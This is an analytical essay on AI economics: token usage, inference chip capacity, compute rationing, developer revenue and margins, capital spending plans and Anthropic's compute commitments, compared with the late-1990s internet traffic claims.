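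A shift towards serving would then mean that *b* has risen relative to *a*. The developer might expect less from research, perhaps because good ideas are running out. Or customers may have started asking for more than the developer can supply, which makes each chip that serves them more valuable. Or investors may want profits sooner, which reduces the present value of research that pays off in two years. Only the first reason implies that the developer has become less optimistic about AI progress.

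AI companies sometimes move compute from research to customers because demand surges unexpectedly, not because they have lost faith in research. In March 2025, a craze for ChatGPT's new image generator brought in a million users in an hour. OpenAI borrowed computing power from its research division to keep up, as UncoverAlpha's *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over* recounts. Turning those users away could have sent them to a competitor.

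Research compute can also grow substantially while its share of the total falls. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. If it divided its chips in the same proportions as its spending, research's share fell from 74% to 50% over that year, while research compute tripled from the equivalent of about 284,000 H100s to 870,000.

A shift of compute from customers to research could be more revealing. A developer that turned away customers willing to pay high prices to run more experiments would give up known revenue for an uncertain return, so it would presumably expect a lot from the research. But even a developer with very high hopes for its research might keep serving customers, because it needs their money to pay for next year's chips.

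## Can the chips in place meet the demand for tokens?

At the end of 2025, the world's newest AI chips could probably have processed every token that companies report, at least if most requests were short. But long requests from agents need far more computing per answer, and the chips are divided among many owners, so some companies still ran short in 2026. Such shortages can keep reported usage below demand.

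### From tokens to calculations

To process a token, a model multiplies numbers representing it by its parameters and adds up the results. That takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or two calculations. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these *active parameters* count:

calculations per token ≈ 2 × active parameters + attention

*Attention* is the step in which the model relates a token to the text before it. The model compares the token with every earlier token, so the computation grows with the length of that text.

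Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Suppose it had processed the 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month that Google reported in May 2026. Leaving attention aside, the work would have been:

2 × 32 billion × 3.2 quadrillion ≈ 2 × 10²⁶ calculations

That would require about 320,000 H100 chips running at 25% utilization for 30 days. Google DeepMind had the equivalent of roughly 1.6 million H100s at the end of 2025, so this would take about a fifth of its capacity.

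The true figure is probably lower. Google doesn't publish the size of its models, but it has good reason to use a small one to write search summaries for billions of people. A model with 3 billion active parameters would need about a tenth of the computation for the same tokens. Caching also reduces computation. In the Codex session described earlier, only 2.5% of the tokens needed the full calculation.

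Attention adds to the computation needed to process tokens, and larger models would too. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) infers from prices that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than Kimi K2.6.

### Reading is limited by arithmetic, writing by memory

Chips also have to fetch the model's parameters from memory before they can calculate anything. Epoch AI modeled both steps for Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It assumed that all these chips sit in racks of 72 and run Kimi K2.6. A GB200 rack can do up to 720 quadrillion calculations a second and fetch 576 terabytes a second from memory.

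For a request with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel, so the rack can fetch each parameter once and use it for thousands of tokens. Multiplying by the parameters takes the rack about 0.7 milliseconds, and attention brings the total to about 1 millisecond. At half a byte per parameter, the trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes, which the rack fetches in 0.9 milliseconds. It does this only once per batch, so with hundreds of prompts in a batch, the fetching time is negligible and arithmetic determines the processing time.

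Writing works differently because each new token depends on the one before. The rack has to fetch the 500 gigabytes again for every token, which adds up to 868 milliseconds for a 1,000-token answer. With few users, most of its arithmetic capacity is unused while it fetches the data.

Providers get around this by *batching*, which means writing a token for each of many users every time they fetch the parameters. The rack still has to fetch the cached results for each user's own prompt. For a batch of *B* requests, the total times in milliseconds are roughly:

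memory: 869 + 0.5*B*

arithmetic: 1.5*B*

A provider can read some prompts while it writes answers to others, so the two kinds of work overlap and the slower one determines the total time. The formulas give these theoretical speeds:

| Requests in the batch | Time for the batch | Output tokens per second, whole rack | Output tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 seconds | 109,000 | 1,090 |
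| 400 | 1.07 seconds | 374,000 | 935 |
| 869 | 1.30 seconds | 667,000 | 767 |
| 2,000 | 3.00 seconds | 667,000 | 333 |

Increasing the batch size raises output up to 869 requests, because each fetch of the parameters serves more users. Beyond that, arithmetic is the bottleneck, and adding users slows everyone down without raising output.

Real systems show the same tradeoff. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes tests that the benchmarking group MLCommons ran on Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system. With five requests at a time, the system generated 804 tokens a second, or 161 per user. With 1,536 requests, it generated 48,929 a second but only 32 per user, and one user in ten waited more than nine seconds for the first token. A capacity figure therefore depends on how long users are willing to wait. Epoch AI required at least 35 tokens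 a second for each user.

Another technique, *speculative decoding*, uses a small model to predict several tokens ahead. The large model checks these predictions in one pass and keeps those that match its own, so fetching the parameters once can produce several tokens. Epoch AI estimates that this triples writing speed for a given batch size and raises total output 1.6- to 2-fold. It helps only while a rack is limited by memory rather than arithmetic.

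### From one rack to the world

With further details included, the theoretical model gives 610,000 to 640,000 output tokens a second for a GB200 rack. Real racks are slower because chips wait for one another and software adds overhead. To correct for this, Epoch AI used 111 test runs from a public SemiAnalysis database. The runs were of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture as K2.6. The best fit came from assuming chips reach 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. That lowered the estimate to about 400,000 tokens a second.

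Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks by the end of 2025. If they all ran at this speed, their total output would be:

48,000 × 400,000 ≈ 19 billion output tokens a second

Epoch AI gives 20 billion. GB300 racks are somewhat faster. If their output rose in proportion to their arithmetic speed, the total would be about 23 billion.

Longer requests reduce capacity drastically. The last column below includes input tokens, which most published counts seem to include too:

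| Input and output tokens per request | Output tokens per second | All tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 0.5 billion | 65 billion |

A 128,000-token prompt is 16 times as long as an 8,000-token one, so multiplying by the parameters takes 16 times as long. Attention takes about 256 times as long, because it compares each of 16 times as many tokens with 16 times as much text. By this rough scaling, the time to process the prompt rises from 1 millisecond to about 85 milliseconds.

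The top figure is the least certain. Before the correction, the model overestimated measured speeds fivefold on average, though by less at high output. Even the fastest test runs used much less than a full rack. The estimate also counts racks that Nvidia had sold but customers might not have installed yet, and it assumes that no chips are used for research. But it leaves out the other 60% of the world's AI computing power.

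The estimate for long requests could be too low for agents. Epoch AI treated each request as a single exchange, so the model reads all 128,000 input tokens from scratch. But when SemiAnalysis replays real coding sessions to test chips, most of each request comes from the cache. Capacity then depends heavily on where the provider can keep the caches. SemiAnalysis explains that long conversations can fill the chips' own fast memory, and providers then have to move the overflow to slower storage.

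In a test, the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran 512 coding sessions at a time on eight Nvidia chips. According to Nexithon Technologies, 60% of the work of reading prompts repeated earlier work when there was no extra storage. Adding shared storage for the caches raised output per chip 3.7-fold. WEKA sells such storage, so it may have chosen a favorable setup, but the test suggests that capacity can rise a lot without new chips.

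### Why a company can run short when the world has enough

Google's 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month are about 1.2 billion a second. Exponential View estimates the world total at 40 quadrillion a quarter, which is about 5 billion a second, or 3% to 8% of the capacity in the table's last column. Epoch AI makes a stricter comparison, between all 5 billion and output capacity alone, and still finds enough capacity for short and medium requests.

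This comparison treats the world's chips as one pool, but a company can use only the chips it owns or rents. On the 2025 estimates, Anthropic had 7% of the world's compute and used 40% of that to serve customers, which is only about 3% of the world total. Anthropic's best models may also need more computation per token than Kimi K2.6.

Demand also varies during the day. Suppose a company can process 100 tokens a second, and customers want 150 for eight hours a day and 60 for the other sixteen. It will turn customers away every day, even though its chips are only 73% busy on average.

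### Is demand growing faster than supply?

Epoch AI expected capacity for a given model and request length to grow 3.4-fold a year. This matched the growth in computing power, which would eventually limit capacity because memory speed was growing faster, at 4.1-fold a year. Epoch AI estimated that demand was growing about tenfold a year, based on Google's token count and Exponential View's estimate of the worldwide total.

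Tenfold looks too high for Google, whose total grew 6.7-fold in the year to May 2026. Either rate is well above 3.4, but the difference greatly affects how soon a shortage would arrive. If capacity starts at six times demand, the gap closes in:

years = ln 6 ÷ ln(growth in demand ÷ growth in capacity)

Tenfold demand growth would use up the spare capacity in 1.7 years, and 6.7-fold growth in 2.6.

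Epoch AI also estimated potential demand from the heaviest users. Apple reportedly lets some software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. That buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. At Meta, 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. If there were 25 input tokens for every output token, each employee averaged about a million output tokens a day.

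The world has about 30 million software engineers, and in a 2025 survey 47% of developers said they used AI daily. If those 14 million engineers all used it as heavily, the two ends of the range would be:

14 million × 1 million ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 160 million output tokens a second

14 million × 25 million ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 4 billion output tokens a second

The upper figure is two-thirds of the capacity for medium requests and eight times the capacity for the longest ones. But it assumes every engineer uses up a spending limit that Apple gave only some of its staff. The lower figure includes Meta's tokenmaxxing.

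The estimates also depend on the assumed ratio of input to output. Only about 1% of agentic tokens on OpenRouter are output. At that ratio, Meta's use drops to about 235,000 output tokens per employee per day, and the lower estimate of demand drops from 160 million output tokens a second to 38 million. Requests with that ratio are also much closer to the longest setting in Epoch AI's model, where capacity is smallest. The 38 million would take up 8% of that capacity, while the 160 million takes up less than 3% of the capacity for medium requests. Output tokens alone can therefore be a misleading measure of how much computing people want.

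Epoch AI calls all these proxies imperfect. Nobody outside the companies knows which models processed the tokens, how long the requests were, or how much of the growth came from small models. Prices also changed during the period. More efficient models could reduce demand by letting a small model replace a large one, or increase it by making new uses affordable.

Later data make the supply side look better, at least for agents. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, a November 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, Li found that capacity for agents' requests had grown much faster than raw computing power, which rose only 2.6-fold. The analysis uses an index from Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) that compares chips by their arithmetic speed, their memory and the connections between them. By this measure, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100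 for agents' work, though its arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast, as Nexithon Technologies reports.

The way chips are connected accounts for part of the difference. A GB300 in a group of 72 has about 1.9 times the capacity of a similar chip in a group of eight. Gains from moving to larger groups must slow once most new chips already come in them. Growth in the supply of new chips has also slowed. According to Epoch AI, the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023.

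If capacity keeps growing 4.6-fold a year and demand 6.7-fold, demand will take almost five years to use up a sixfold surplus, rather than 2.6. Google's API traffic grew 4.6-fold in the year to October 2026, as did capacity for agents. That could mean chips were limiting its traffic, but the match could easily be a coincidence, since Google's customers send many kinds of requests.

OpenRouter's traffic grew 46-fold in a year, far faster than any estimate of growth in chip capacity. This was possible because the marketplace handles only a small part of the world's inference, so its customers could use chips that had been doing other work. The same chips could also process more tokens because models needed less compute per token and caching increased.

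*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, Epoch AI, October 2026) raised the opposite possibility, that supply might outrun demand. Li and Bye estimated how many chips manufacturers could make from 2025 to 2027, using projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the part that limits chip production. Running the best current models around the clock, those chips could supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Selling only 20% of the compute at current prices would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year, but on recent trends the leading developers' annualized revenue would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

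The May and October analyses differ partly because they measure demand differently. The May analysis uses growth in tokens, many of which are cheap or cached, while the October analysis uses growth in revenue, which was about fivefold a year. The October analysis also assumes fixed prices, although a glut of capacity would lower them. Customers might then use all the capacity and still pay far less than $2.6 trillion.

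### When did companies ration use?

The clearest evidence of rationing comes from Anthropic in the spring of 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that Anthropic's servers weren't keeping up with demand, leaving paying customers with usage limits and outages. Anthropic capped use during peak hours and, according to Epoch AI, encouraged customers to work at other times. A source told Axios that the company also scheduled training around the peaks.

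A company may limit subscribers because its heaviest users cost more than they pay, so usage limits alone don't prove a shortage of chips. But that reason would apply at any hour, so peak-hour limits suggest that chips were scarce at busy times.

Anthropic had partly chosen this risk. Its chief executive had signaled that he would rather lose some customers in the short term than buy too much capacity. OpenAI responded to Anthropic's peak-hour cap by saying it would double its own limits, which suggests it had capacity to spare. Some customers Anthropic turned away could therefore have gone to OpenAI, and their use would still have counted in the industry's total.

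A year earlier, during the image-generator craze, OpenAI had been the company short of chips. Anthropic's shortage seems to have continued into the third quarter of 2026, when it was still buying expensive short-term computing, which a company with enough chips would be unlikely to do. By November, though, press reports blamed OpenAI's flat revenue on weak demand for its new model rather than a lack of chips.

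Epoch AI's overview of the chip market, listed on its *AI chips* page, still described demand as outstripping supply in November. Companies buy chips for future use, so demand for chips doesn't show whether customers were being refused tokens at the time.

The evidence from prices is more mixed. Sellers normally raise prices in a shortage, but *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that posted prices for a given model fell about 10% a year over 2025 and 2026. Adjusted for improvements in quality, prices fell by about half. AI companies often ration usage with quotas instead of raising prices, perhaps because a price rise could drive customers to a competitor for good.

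Zhu also found that the price per completed task stopped falling. The main cause, rather than scarcity, was that reasoning models used more tokens for each task, which offset the lower price per token.

In Ramp's data, the average price per token peaked in March 2026, around the time of Anthropic's peak-hour caps, and then fell. The timing fits a shortage that eased over the summer, but the switch to cheaper models would have lowered the average anyway.

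### What a shortage does to usage figures

At any moment, a company can't process more tokens than customers want or more than its chips can produce:

recorded use = the smaller of demand and capacity

In the daily example above, customers wanted an average of 90 tokens a second but the company recorded only 73. Over longer periods, a shortage can also hide most of the growth in demand. Suppose demand starts at 80 and grows tenfold a year, while capacity starts at 100 and grows 3.4-fold:

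| | Demand | Capacity | Recorded use | Yearly growth in recorded use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 100 | 80 | |
| After one year | 800 | 340 | 340 | 4.3-fold |
| After two years | 8,000 | 1,156 | 1,156 | 3.4-fold |

In the second year, recorded use grows exactly as fast as capacity. Recorded use would be the same whether demand had grown fivefold or fiftyfold, so it shows only that demand was at least as high as capacity. Its growth also reflects how many chips someone ordered a year or more earlier.

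The end of a shortage distorts the figures in the opposite direction. When a new data center opens, customers who had been waiting can use more, and token counts jump even if demand hasn't changed that month. An outside observer could easily mistake the jump for the effect of a better model, especially if the company releases one at the same time.

However, token capacity isn't completely fixed in the short run. A company short of chips can move free users to a smaller model. If that model needs a tenth of the computing per token, the same chips can process roughly ten times as many tokens. The company's token count could then rise sharply because it had too few chips to give everyone its best model.

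## Is usage less speculative than capital spending?

Paying for tokens is less speculative than building a data center to produce them, because the buyer gets the output at once and can stop buying. But usage is still partly speculative, because some of the money spent on tokens comes from investors who are themselves speculating.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, lists data center spending plans for 2026 of $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta, for a total of about $740 billion at the upper end. The same four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026), so the plans imply an increase of about 80%.

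The plans kept changing during the year. Angelo (2026) gives them as they stood in February, and Bloomberg's *US Big Tech ratchets up AI spending to $725b this year* (2026) as they stood at the start of May:

| Planned spending for 2026 | February | May | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $185 billion | $190 billion | $205 billion |
| Microsoft | no figure for the calendar year | $190 billion | $170 billion |
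| Meta | $135 billion | $145 billion | $145 billion |
| Total | over $630 billion | $725 billion | $740 billion |

Most of the rise between February and May came from Microsoft, which had given its first estimate for the calendar year by May. Subtracting the other three companies' figures from the February total leaves about $110 billion for Microsoft, so its estimate added $80 billion of the $95 billion increase. By October its figure was $20 billion lower. That could be a cut or a different way of counting, since Microsoft's financial year ends in June.

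Higher spending doesn't always buy more computing power, either. Microsoft's finance chief attributed $25 billion of the company's planned $190 billion in spending, or 13%, to rising memory prices.

### Stakes, timing and auditing

| | Token counts | Revenue | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the spender risks | Nothing, if the use is free | Usually a month's bill | Several years of cash |
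| When a mistake shows | Within days or weeks | At the next bill or renewal | After the data center opens |
| Who checks the figure | The company itself | Auditors, for annual accounts | Auditors for past spending, nobody for plans |
| What can raise it without more useful work | Counting cached tokens, rewarding staff for heavy use | Gross booking, annualizing an unusually good month | Dearer chips, land or power |

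The larger stakes do give the builder of a data center a reason to be careful, and the big cloud companies know things that outsiders don't. Amazon can see its customers' orders before it decides how much to build. In the third quarter of 2026, four of the five biggest spenders had capital spending that exceeded the cash from their operations. Executives who accept that presumably believe their own forecasts. But they may also fear losing customers to a rival that builds more, and spending for that reason is weak evidence about how useful AI will be.

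Capital spending is better audited than most usage figures. A listed company's past spending appears in its audited accounts, while Google announces its token counts in speeches and earnings calls. Run rates can be even less rigorous. Forlini notes that companies sometimes extrapolate a single day's revenue to a whole year, and that OpenAI declined to explain how it calculates its figure. Filings are stricter, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the third-quarter revenue in Anthropic's filing was unaudited.

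### The case for usage

Nathan Lambert made an early case for watching usage in his 2025 Interconnects essay. He argued that the leading models had already reached the top of most benchmarks, so token growth was more worth watching than another test result. He thought that use was growing exponentially even with the models held constant, and that a lot of it was profitable. He also suggested giving OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue forecasts a bit more credit, which extends the argument from past use to future use.

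OpenAI's revenue for 2025 beat its forecast by $100 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026), but its forecasts of cash burn were much less accurate. In early 2025 the company expected to burn about $8 billion in 2026. It raised that to $17 billion later in the year and to $25 billion in early 2026, and by December the expected figure was $45 billion, according to a report that Forlini cites. In the first three of those forecasts, the outlook for 2030, which nobody can check yet, hardly changed, at $41 billion, $38 billion and then $39 billion of positive cash flow.

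A company can learn from usage within months that its forecast was too low or too high, which it can't learn from a half-built data center. In 2025, demand for ChatGPT and OpenAI's API exceeded the company's expectations, so it bought expensive computing capacity at short notice. But ChatGPT reportedly missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of that year.

### How much of the demand do investors pay for?

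A provider that sells tokens for less than they cost to produce is buying usage with its investors' money. The leading companies don't seem to do this on average. Kahn confirms that serving customers took only about 15% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's margin was much thinner but still positive at 33% in 2025, down from 40% in 2024 and below its 46% target.

Those margins leave out the cost of research. A stricter test is how much higher prices would have to be to cover everything, if customers bought just as much:

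price rise needed = operating loss ÷ revenue

Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so prices about 3% higher would have covered all its operating costs, including research. In the second quarter it made an operating profit of $974 million, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). OpenAI depends far more on investors. In early 2026 it forecast revenue of $30 billion and a cash burn of $25 billion for the year. With cash burn as a rough estimate of its operating loss, OpenAI would have needed prices 83% higher to cover its operating costs.

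Anthropic's bank balance supports the same conclusion about its own sales. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had used only $10 billion of investors' money. Tully puts its cash and short-term investments at $122 billion, which would mean it had used $19 billion. Anthropic's revenue from the start of 2024 to September 2026 was about $38 billion, so customers have funded most of its spending.

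Subscriptions are the most likely form of usage to be sold below cost. Lambert expected them to be profitable on the average user but thought the heaviest users probably cost more than they paid. Subscriptions brought Anthropic $6.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 21% of its revenue, which limits how much they can distort the revenue figures. They could distort token counts more, because heavy users pay nothing extra for additional use.

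Startups can also pass investors' money on to model developers. Suppose a coding startup charges each user $20 a month and spends $30 on tokens to serve them. The developer records $30 of revenue per user, but $10 of it comes from the startup's investors. If the investors stop covering the difference, the startup has to raise its price or cut its token use, and the developer loses some of that revenue.

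This adjustment has the least evidence because Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish separate figures for sales to startups that lose money on their users.

### Suppliers that finance their customers

Suppliers finance AI developers on a much larger scale. The chip company AMD committed to buying up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock and to supplying it with computing capacity expected to exceed $20 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. These total $77 billion, more than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

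Most of this money doesn't directly inflate Anthropic's usage figures, though. It goes from a supplier to Anthropic and back to the supplier in exchange for chips or cloud services, which raises the supplier's revenue without requiring anyone to buy tokens from Anthropic.

People cite cloud revenue as proof that the capital spending is paying off. In spring 2026, after a quarter in which Google's cloud revenue rose 63% to $20 billion, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies said recent revenue growth justified the spending. Some of that revenue came from Anthropic, in which Google is an investor, but Anthropic can't have accounted for most of the growth. Google's cloud revenue was about $7.7 billion higher than a year earlier, while Anthropic's entire compute bill for the quarter, spread over several suppliers, was about $3.4 billion.

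The money can also reach Anthropic's sales, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft invest in the company, supply it and buy its models. The amount they buy for their own use, rather than for resale, would show how large this effect is.

### Trial budgets

Anthropic's customers from last year had come to spend about nine times as much. Customers' spending would have fallen if most companies' trials of AI had failed, so this is good evidence that many trials succeeded, although larger trials can also increase spending.

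The contracts suggest that customers want to remain free to cut their spending. By June 2026 they had promised Anthropic $10.8 billion, which was less than three months of revenue at the second-quarter pace. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been offering cheaper tokens to businesses that sign non-cancelable, multi-year deals with a minimum spend. If many of them accept, Anthropic's revenue will become steadier, but it will also take longer to fall after customers stop finding the models useful.

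### Fixed costs and flexible customers

Anthropic can't leave its own suppliers so easily. Some of its long-term contracts are *take-or-pay*, which means it has to pay for a minimum amount of computing even if it doesn't use it. As of its November 2 filing, $69.8 billion of its purchase and lease commitments was due in the twelve months after September 30, and only about $4.3 billion of that came under agreements with unmet conditions or termination rights. A year of revenue at the third-quarter pace would be $67.8 billion, so without further growth these payments would exceed Anthropic's revenue, even before salaries.

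Anthropic has plenty of cash, and its revenue will probably grow. But it told investors to expect its growth rate to decline over time, and it could have difficulty meeting the commitments if growth stopped.

The size of the total commitment depends on which report one reads:

| Total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | KSL, on a confidential draft | Spending with six partners over a decade |
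| At least $475 billion, or up to $750 billion | Kahn, on the October filing | Cloud computing alone, or cloud computing plus chip leases |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | Forlini, on the October filing | $417 billion starting in 2026 or 2027, plus an estimated range for capacity starting from 2028 to 2031 |
| $630 billion | Tully, on the October filing | Seven contracts for infrastructure services and equipment leases |
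| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz, on the October filing | A rough overall total |
| $895.4 billion | EconoTimes, on the November 2 amendment | All purchase and lease commitments |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes, on the November 10 amendment | Purchase and lease obligations |

Some of the difference is simply time, because Anthropic kept signing contracts. The parts of the earliest total show where it started, in billions of dollars:

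111.1 (Google) + 110 (Amazon) + 31.4 (Microsoft) + 161.2 (Broadcom) + 84.5 (xAI) + 20 (AMD) ≈ 518

By late October, the deals with xAI, now part of SpaceX, had grown to as much as $120.5 billion. The November 2 amendment set the minimum for Google at $121.3 billion.

The totals also differ in how firm a commitment must be to count. Reuters reported that Anthropic either couldn't cancel about 80% of the $518 billion or had to pay it regardless of usage. The first four items in the sum make up 80%, while Anthropic could cancel most of the xAI deals with 90 days' notice. Of the later $895.4 billion, $213.8 billion is under agreements with termination rights or unmet conditions. But that total omits another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts with no fixed amount. Depending on what one counts, the total based on the November 2 amendment could be anywhere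 from about $680 billion to $1.07 trillion.

Even a firm contract doesn't guarantee that the computing power will exist. Radar Digital lists a supplier's ability to get financing, find facilities and get regulatory approval among the conditions. If lenders become more cautious, some capacity could arrive late or not at all. About half of the $895.4 billion also falls due after 2030, when chips and models will be very different.

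### When internet traffic doubled every 100 days

A usage figure helped justify overbuilding in the late 1990s, when telecom executives, journalists and officials often repeated that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The claim was associated with UUNET, a large network operator owned by the telecom company WorldCom, and the US Commerce Department repeated it in *The Emerging Digital Economy* (1998).

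Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, two researchers at AT&T Labs, checked it in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998). Network operators published little about their traffic, so the two pieced together estimates from public information about the capacity of the networks and how heavily people used them. They found that traffic was roughly doubling each year. The difference is much bigger than it sounds:

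yearly growth if traffic doubles every 100 days = 2^(365 ÷ 100) ≈ 12.5-fold

Over three years, that would multiply traffic by about 2,000. Doubling once a year multiplies it by eight.

The claim had some basis. Coffman and Odlyzko estimate that traffic grew about tenfold a year in 1995 and 1996, when the web was spreading to the general public. The growth rate then fell back, but people kept quoting the old one.

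Telecom companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than anyone needed at the time, and much of it sat unused for years. The traffic claim was only one cause of this glut. Money was also easy to raise, and better equipment let each fiber carry much more data. WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002 after a huge accounting fraud, but internet traffic kept growing at about the rate that Coffman and Odlyzko had measured. Investors can therefore lose money even when usage doubles every year, if companies have built for faster growth.

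Growth rates for AI usage also differ widely. OpenRouter's weekly tokens grew 46-fold in a year, which is faster than doubling every 100 days, while Google's API traffic grew 4.6-fold. A data center planned on OpenRouter's rate would assume ten times as much growth in one year as one planned on Google's. That plan could be badly wrong even if both figures are accurate, because a marketplace that is winning customers from elsewhere can grow much faster than the whole industry.

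The precedent also weakens the case for treating usage and capital spending as independent evidence. If executives order chips because they have seen a very high token count, their orders are not further evidence that the count is right. Outsiders can check such figures somewhat better than they could in 1998, because they can compare token counts with audited revenue and with estimates of how many tokens the world's chips could produce. Those comparisons can catch a wild exaggeration, but probably not a figure that is off by a factor of two.

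### Autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026 the signals seemed to conflict. Technology shares fell and OpenAI's revenue stopped growing, but Google reported a large rise in API traffic and several companies raised their spending plans.

The first fall in AI stocks had little to do with usage. They dropped on October 8 after news that OpenAI's annualized revenue was much lower than people had believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). The lower figure reflected only how OpenAI books partner sales, and no customer had used fewer tokens.

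On October 30, Nasdaq 100 companies lost more than $1 trillion of market value. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes this partly to the scale of AI spending and partly to a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. The companies were planning to spend more, and investors marked down their shares partly for that reason, so spending plans and share prices, both signals of expectations, moved in opposite directions.

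Then, on December 4, the report came out that OpenAI's run rate had been flat for two months. Nvidia's shares fell 8%, though the company was also dealing with the aftermath of its chief executive's Senate hearing. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12%. Anthropic's shares were roughly flat that day and still 45% above their price in November's public offering. Investors were evidently still willing to bet on AI, but less so on OpenAI and its suppliers.

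OpenAI's stall and Google's growth cover different months, and the two companies' figures roughly agree where they overlap. Google's API rate rose about 40% between July and October. OpenAI's revenue grew by half between the second and third quarters, then stalled in October and November.

There is some evidence that customers moved to competitors in October and November rather than using less AI. OpenRouter's traffic kept rising steeply through November, and Forlini cites its data as showing that Google's new Neon model was gaining share. But OpenRouter handles only a small part of the market. Google's next API figure and Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue would be much better tests, and neither was available in early December.

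OpenAI's revenue in November fell short of the company's forecast, so that forecast can already be judged. The spending plans will take much longer to judge because many of the data centers haven't opened. For the plans to succeed, customers must at least eventually pay back what the assets cost. If everything the four companies bought in 2026 lasted six years on average, that would take about $123 billion a year, before electricity, staff and interest. Some of it will come from advertising and ordinary cloud services. OpenAI's run rate and Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue added up to about $118 billion, but much of that was already being spent on older chips.

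## Does growing usage mean more capable AI?

Growing paid usage is evidence that AI models have become more useful, and better coding agents were probably the main reason usage grew so fast in early 2026. But usage growth can fail to track capability for months. Most of OpenRouter's token growth in 2026 came from cheap models that are less capable than the best ones, and Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in a quarter when its models improved quickly.

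The argument for a link starts from what customers pay for. Suppose fixing a bug is worth $50 to a software company. An agent's attempt costs $2 in tokens, plus $20 of an engineer's time to check the result. If *p* is the chance that the fix works, an attempt is worth paying for when:

50 × *p* > 22, or *p* > 44%

Raising a model's success rate from 40% to 50% takes it from getting none of this work to getting all of it. If customers start paying for much more work soon after a release, and prices haven't changed, the new model has probably crossed this kind of threshold for many tasks at once.

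The same example shows why use doesn't rise in proportion to ability. A model that improved from 50% to 90% would be far more valuable to the company, but the company wouldn't give it any more bugs to fix. Price has a limited effect here, because even free tokens would lower the threshold only to 40%. Price matters much more when fixes are easy to check.

### Coding agents in early 2026

Coding is a good test case because programmers can often check an agent's work by running the code. Coding was also already a large part of AI use. The technology news site Dataconomy reports that programming grew from 11% to over 50% of OpenRouter's tokens during 2025.

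| Quarter | Some of the models released | Anthropic's revenue | OpenRouter's weekly tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | about $2.0 billion | 5.4 trillion in early December |
| Q1 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex | $4.73 billion | about 27 trillion in March |
| Q2 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | $11.56 billion | 31 trillion in late May |
| Q3 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | $17.0 billion | about 70 trillion in September |

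Anthropic's revenue grew about 1.4-fold between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, then about 2.4-fold in each of the next two quarters. Its models had started improving faster shortly before revenue growth sped up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist found that Anthropic's best scores on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmark results into one number, began rising about twice as fast in late 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, also found that the pace of improvement had roughly doubled since October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times.

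METR also estimates *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need to do them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released in February. Opus 4.5, released three months earlier, had a time horizon of about five hours.

Other explanations for the revenue surge are weaker. According to YipitData's figures, API prices barely fell that spring. Existing customers probably provided most of the growth, and tokenmaxxing seems to have been concentrated at a few very large firms.

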